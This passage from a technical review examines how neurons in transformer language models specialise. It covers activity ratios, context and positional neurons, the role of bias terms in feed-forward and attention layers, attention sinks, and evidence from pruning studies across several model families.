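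$$f = \frac{f_A + f_B}{2}$$

A neuron that fires on 1% of code and 1% of prose has the same overall rate, 1%, as one that fires on 2% of code and never on prose. By activity ratio, the first is completely general and the second is entirely specific to code.

A strong specialist by this measure does have to be fairly sparse on mixed text. If a neuron fires on 60% of all tokens, for example, it must fire on at least 20% of each dataset, so it can't fire more than five times as often on one as on the other. This requirement could help explain why feed-forward pruning had its largest advantage in OPT-1.3B, the only ReLU model in that comparison. But OPT-1.3B is one model, and it differed from the others in more than its activation function.

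The detector for "he", "him" and "himself" is an example of a sparse but widely useful neuron. It is off on the great majority of tokens, but these words appear in novels, news and court opinions. Dead neurons are even sparser and serve no task.

Other neurons respond to a token's position instead of its content. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring how much a token's position reveals about whether a neuron fires:

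$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t \log\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

where $f_t$ is how often the neuron fires at position $t$, $f$ is its overall firing rate and $T$ is the length of the text. A neuron that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second would score $\log 2$, or about 0.69. They counted a neuron as positional if it scored above 0.05. In the second layer of OPT-125M, ten such neurons each fire only in certain ranges of positions, and together they cover the whole text. Because the pattern is the same in Wikipedia articles, mathematics and code, these neurons would look general in almost any comparison of tasks.

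A sparse neuron can also respond to many unrelated things. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied this using sparse probing in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers, each using at most $k$ neurons, to detect more than 100 features of the text, such as its language or a particular phrase. If one neuron is enough to detect a feature, it may be dedicated to that feature. If several are needed, the feature may be spread over them, or it may combine simpler features that each have their own neuron.

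In early layers, they found neurons that reliably separated phrases such as "social security" from phrases containing only one of the two words. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Its 20 strongest activations showed little of this variety.

The model can still tell the phrases apart by adding up the activations of several neurons. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 2 on "social security" and up to 3 on various other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their sum is 6 for "social security" and at most 3 for anything else. This works well for phrases because two phrases of the same length can't end at the same position. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of Pythia 1B whose sum separates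 "social security" from other phrases almost perfectly. They infer from the neurons' weights and biases that the first quarter of feed-forward layers share neurons between features much more than later layers do.

This seems to conflict with the word detectors in early layers of OPT. Model size probably explains some of the difference, because the smaller OPT models had fewer detectors and the largest Pythia model in the study is about a tenth the size of the largest OPT model. The models also use different activation functions, ReLU in OPT and GELU in Pythia. And there are far more phrases than words, so a model is less able to have a separate neuron for each phrase.

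The middle layers of Pythia contain better candidates for specialists, which Gurnee and colleagues call context neurons. One fires on French text, another on patents, and one in layer 6 of Pythia 1B fires on the word "return" only in Go code. How sparse such a neuron looks depends on the test data. The French neuron would be off for almost all tokens in English web text but on for most tokens in a French novel.

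Ablating a context neuron by setting it to zero made predictions worse in its own context and hardly affected others, so the neuron was specialised in its effect on predictions as well as in when it fired. The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. Removing one French neuron increased the prediction loss on French by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the larger model has other neurons that carry the same information.

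## Bias terms and whether they explain specialisation

How often a feed-forward neuron fires depends partly on its bias, the learned constant that the layer adds to the neuron's input. The paper on the 2023 pruning experiment suggests that biases might explain why OPT's feed-forward neurons separate code from general text more sharply than Galactica's. This is plausible because a negative bias can make a neuron more selective, and no bias in an attention layer does the same. But biases can be at most part of the explanation, since Galactica's neurons specialise without them, and Pythia has them yet shows little contrast between its attention and feed-forward layers.

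### A threshold in the feed-forward layer

A ReLU neuron with input weights $w$ and bias $b$ has the activation $\max(0,\, w \cdot x + b)$, so it fires only when $w \cdot x$ is greater than $-b$. If $w \cdot x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the neuron fires on a share $\Phi(b)$ of tokens, where $\Phi(b)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $b$. Biases of 0, −1 and −2 give firing rates of 50%, 16% and 2.3%.

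A negative bias can also exaggerate the difference between two kinds of text. Suppose $w \cdot x$ averages 1 on code and 0 on other text, with a variance of 1 on both. The table shows how the bias changes the neuron's activity ratio, where a GELU neuron counts as firing when its activation is positive.

| Activation function and bias | Firing rate on code and other text | Ratio of firing rates | Ratio of mean absolute activations |
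|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0 | 84% and 50% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| ReLU, −2 | 16% and 2.3% | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| GELU, 0 | 84% and 50% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| GELU, −2 | 16% and 2.3% | 7.0 | 2.3 |

The neuron reads the same direction of the residual stream in every row. With ReLU, a bias of −2 makes it look far more specialised for code by either measure. With GELU, the ratio of firing rates rises just as much, but the ratio of mean absolute activations doesn't, because inputs below zero give small negative activations instead of zeros. When the bias is strongly negative, these make up most of the mean absolute activation. How much a bias raises a neuron's specialisation score depends on both the activation function and the measure.

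### Constants in attention

A value bias $b_V$ can't act as a threshold. Adding it to every value gives

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(W_V x_j + b_V) = \sum_j a_{ij} W_V x_j + b_V \sum_j a_{ij} = \sum_j a_{ij} W_V x_j + b_V$$

because the attention weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one. After the output matrix, the head adds the same vector, $W_O b_V$, to the residual stream at every token. *BEFT* (2025) uses this derivation to show that a value bias can have the same effect as a bias on the layer's output. We could therefore remove the value bias, add $W_O b_V$ to the output bias, and leave the model's predictions unchanged.

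This change would still affect the attention neurons' activity scores. A neuron that varies around zero without its value bias will vary around that bias when the bias is present. A score based on mean absolute activation could then make the neuron look more general than it is, even though the head does exactly the same thing.

Queries and keys are more complicated. With a query bias $b_Q$ and a key bias $b_K$, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$, before dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, is

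$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i)\cdot b_K + b_Q \cdot b_K$$

The softmax compares the scores of different tokens $j$ for one query $i$. The last two terms are the same for every $j$, so they multiply the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. The key bias appears only in these two terms. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, conclude that a model can drop this bias with no effect.

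The second term remains. It depends on the token being attended to but not on the token attending to it, so it raises the scores of some tokens for every query. Suppose a query scores three tokens equally before the query bias adds 2 to the first token's score. The first token's attention weight then rises from 0.33 to 0.79. The bias adds the same amount to that token's score for any other query.

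Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) tested these predictions in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* by replacing the biases in RoBERTa-large with random numbers between −5 and 5. The table shows the model's accuracy on three classification tasks.

| Task | Original | Random key biases | Random query biases | Random value biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 96.4% | 96.4% | 70.1% | 49.1% |
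| Whether one sentence follows from another | 90.6% | 90.6% | 41.0% | 31.8% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 92.1% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 36.8% |

Changing the key biases made no difference, as expected from the algebra. Random value biases did cause damage, but they add a large random constant at every token, which disturbs all the input to later layers. The damage therefore doesn't show that the original value biases held information about these tasks.

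The derivation assumes that position doesn't enter the dot product. Many models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) gives the resulting score as $q_i R_{j-i} k_j^{\top}$, where $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation set by the distance between the tokens. The terms containing $b_K$ vary with $j$, so they no longer cancel, and a key bias can make a head attend more to tokens at certain distances. The query bias's term also varies with distance, so its effect on a token's score is no longer exactly the same for every query. Pythia uses rotary encoding, so its key biases may matter, but they still affect only how a head distributes its attention.

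### Testing the proposal about OPT

In the 2023 plots of activity ratios, OPT-1.3B's feed-forward neurons had a much sharper distribution than Galactica-1.3B's, and a few of OPT's neurons seemed particularly specialised for code. The author thought this was probably because OPT uses biases to reduce its neurons' activations, while Galactica has no biases. In most of OPT's layers, over 80% of the biases were negative, though layer 2 had mostly positive ones. The author also suggested that the difference might come from the activation functions, since OPT uses ReLU and Galactica uses GELU.

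The 2023 method scored feed-forward neurons by how often their activations were positive. ReLU and GELU are positive for the same inputs, so switching between them in a trained model wouldn't directly change that score. This slightly favours biases as the explanation, although the activation function could still affect what the neurons learn during training.

However, the sign of a bias doesn't determine how often a neuron fires. If $m$ is the average of the vectors that the layer reads, then

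$$w \cdot x + b = w \cdot (x - m) + (w \cdot m + b)$$

and the neuron's real threshold depends on $w \cdot m + b$. A neuron with a bias of −1 and an average input of +1 before the bias behaves like one with no bias and an average input of zero. For the same reason, a model with no biases can still give its neurons thresholds, as long as the average vector isn't zero. A good check would be whether OPT's most code-specific neurons tend to have the most negative values of $w \cdot m + b$.

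A sharper distribution of activity also doesn't necessarily make pruning more selective. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned feed-forward neurons, the gap between the damage to code and the damage to general text was nearly as large in Galactica, which has no biases, as in OPT. Pythia has biases, yet its feed-forward neurons had the smallest gap of the four models and were about as selective as its attention neurons. Biases therefore seem neither necessary nor sufficient for feed-forward neurons to specialise.

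Galactica and RoBERTa offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because both use GELU and dropout but only RoBERTa has biases. RoBERTa's feed-forward gap was 5.9 points larger, which would fit a modest effect of biases. But RoBERTa is also a smaller model that learned to fill in masked words, so the difference could easily have another cause. OPT uses ReLU but has biases and dropout like RoBERTa, and their feed-forward gaps differ by only 1.3 points, which suggests that ReLU matters little for this measure.

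No two of these models differ only in their biases, so comparing them can't rule out that biases contribute to specialisation. Biases might, for example, contribute only in models trained with dropout, and Pythia was trained without it. Training the same model with and without biases, then pruning both, would be a much better test.

### Large weights and negative biases in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion about biases. They treat large input weights combined with large negative biases as a sign that neurons are shared between many features.

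Their argument starts from a simple construction. Suppose a model has $n$ features, such as phrases, and only one of them can be present at a time. It stores them in two dimensions by placing them at equal distances around a circle of radius $\alpha$. Each feature has one neuron, and the neuron's input weights point to that feature's position on the circle. When a feature is present, its own neuron receives $\alpha^2$ and the two nearest neurons receive $\alpha^2 \cos(2\pi/n)$. For the right neuron to output 1 and all the others 0, the model needs

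$$\alpha^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2 \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

When the number of features increases from five to ten, the length of the weights grows from 1.20 to 2.29 and the bias falls from −0.45 to −4.24. As the features become more crowded, the model needs larger weights to distinguish neighbouring features and more negative biases to keep the wrong neurons from activating.

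Gurnee and colleagues therefore multiplied the length of each neuron's input weights by its bias. In all seven Pythia models, the early layers differed strikingly from the rest, in the direction the construction predicts. They inferred from this that early layers do more of this sharing.

The product of a neuron's weight norm and bias doesn't show how often the neuron fires. If the inputs are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in every direction, $w \cdot x$ has a standard deviation of $\|w\|$, and the firing rate is $\Phi(b/\|w\|)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Two neurons can then have the same product of −4 but very different firing rates. A neuron with a weight norm of 4 and a bias of −1 fires on about 40% of tokens, while one with a weight norm of 1 and a bias of −4 fires on about 0.003%.

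Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that something other than sharing could produce the same pattern of weights. The construction has as many neurons as features, whereas the layers they want to explain have fewer neurons than features. They tested only the Pythia family of models.

Even so, their explanation is a good reason not to equate negative biases with specialisation. A negative bias silences a neuron when its input is weak. This helps a neuron that responds only to code, but it also helps one that responds to hundreds of unrelated phrases and has to ignore near matches.

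### Sparse models without biases

Many current models, including Llama, leave out biases. LLaDA-8B shares Llama 3's architecture and still tolerates high sparsity, so this kind of sparsity does not require explicit biases.

Constants do seem to help when researchers impose more sparsity than a model can easily tolerate. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, studied a method that sets small activations to zero before they enter a weight matrix $W$. They then added what they call spontaneous neurons, a vector $\alpha$ that is the same for every token:

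$$y = W\,S(x) + W\alpha$$

Here $S(x)$ is the input with its small entries set to zero. The term $W\alpha$ doesn't depend on the input, so it can become an ordinary bias after training. Xu and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the vectors $\alpha$, one for each matrix, to bring the sparse model's predictions closer to those of the original. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text.

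| Model | Original | 50% zeros | 50% zeros with constants | 60% zeros | 60% zeros with constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.75 | 8.34 | 7.83 | 11.62 | 9.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.49 | 6.00 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 6.51 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.99 | 9.75 | 9.26 | 11.38 | 10.42 |

The constants recovered between about a quarter and two thirds of the lost performance. At 25% sparsity, where little performance had been lost, they made Llama and Mistral very slightly worse.

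A likely reason is that the small activations don't average to zero. Setting them to zero removes both a consistent contribution and one that varies with the text, and a bias term can restore only the consistent part. Adding the bias term therefore resembles switching from zero ablation to mean ablation. The repair is general by design, since the model receives the same vector whether it is processing code or poetry.

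Xu and colleagues report that added constants help feed-forward layers substantially more than attention, but the difference in their figures is small. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at 50% sparsity, perplexity fell from 17.03 to 15.57 with constants only in the feed-forward layers, to 15.74 with constants only in attention, and to 15.43 with both. When they added a constant to one feed-forward layer at a time, early layers gained the most.

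Training an ordinary bias directly did not work nearly as well. One bias vector left the same model's perplexity at 17.07, and 16 of them lowered it only to 16.43. Because a bias can equal any $W\alpha$, the lower expressiveness that Xu and colleagues attribute to ordinary biases can't fully explain the gap. More likely, $\alpha$ does better because its updates pass through the pretrained weights, which helps training find a good constant. If so, a model may benefit from a constant signal but not learn it through its bias terms.

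### Attention sinks as a kind of bias

Attention layers can also produce something like a bias without having a parameter for it. If $s$ is the attention sink, usually the first token, we can split the head's output into two parts:

$$z_i = a_{is} v_s + \sum_{j \neq s} a_{ij} v_j$$

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the first part as an implicit bias because it is nearly the same across positions and inputs. When earlier researchers trained GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value that every token could attend to, the sinks disappeared, along with the very large activations that usually accompany them. This is fairly strong evidence that the sinks were substituting for a missing parameter.

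Gu and colleagues compare attention sinks to key biases. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vectors are unusually small, so it absorbs attention without adding much to the output. Their "key bias" is an extra learned key that can receive attention, not a constant added to every key. When they trained models with this extra key, the sink moved to it from the first token, but value biases did not have this effect.

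An ordinary query bias can also help create an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) compared each head's query bias with the keys that positional information produces. In layers 4 to 11, the first position's key aligned strongly with the query bias, while the keys of other positions tended to point away from it. Because the bias is added to every query, this alignment raises the first token's score for all of them.

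Sinks can also give a whole head something like a threshold. Suppose a head is choosing between the sink, with a score of 5, and one other token, with a score of $r$. The other token's weight is

$$a = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{5} + e^{r}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{5 - r}}$$

A weak match with $r = 2$ gets a weight of 0.05, and a strong one with $r = 8$ gets 0.95. The head outputs almost nothing unless there is a good match, much like a feed-forward neuron with a negative bias. Head L16H25 in Llama 2 7B, which becomes active on code, behaves this way.

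Sinks occur across different kinds of text. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads put more than 30% of their attention on the first token on average, and 91% still did when Gu and colleagues replaced the text with random tokens. The share of such heads hardly changed across the 17 kinds of text in the Pile. However, different heads could make up that share on different kinds of text, so specialised heads could still exist.

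### A learned bias in vision transformers

In *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026) trained models with an explicit version of this preference for certain tokens. Each head calculates a number $b_j = w_b \cdot x_j$ for token $j$ and adds it to that token's score for every query. This number depends on the input, so it isn't a bias in the usual sense. Without rotary encoding, a query bias produces a term of the same form, because $b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j)$ is also the dot product of a fixed vector and $x_j$.

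The learned number $b_j$ was a better guide to a token's relevance in deeper layers. Its correlation with the average score a token received from all queries, before adding $b_j$, rose from about 0.5 in early layers to about 0.98 in the last ones. In late layers, heads mostly favoured the same tokens whichever token the query came from. Herr and colleagues used this to skip tokens with low values of $b_j$, keeping 90% of tokens in the first layer and 10% in the last. When they retrained a small model to skip tokens this way, its image classification accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.6%.

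The study tested vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words, and no language models. Every patch can attend to every other patch, whereas tokens in a decoder can't attend to later ones. Late heads in language models also often favour one token, the sink, so they could show a similar pattern. That would not show that the heads are task-specific, because a head can favour the same tokens for every query within one input and still be useful for many tasks or for only one.
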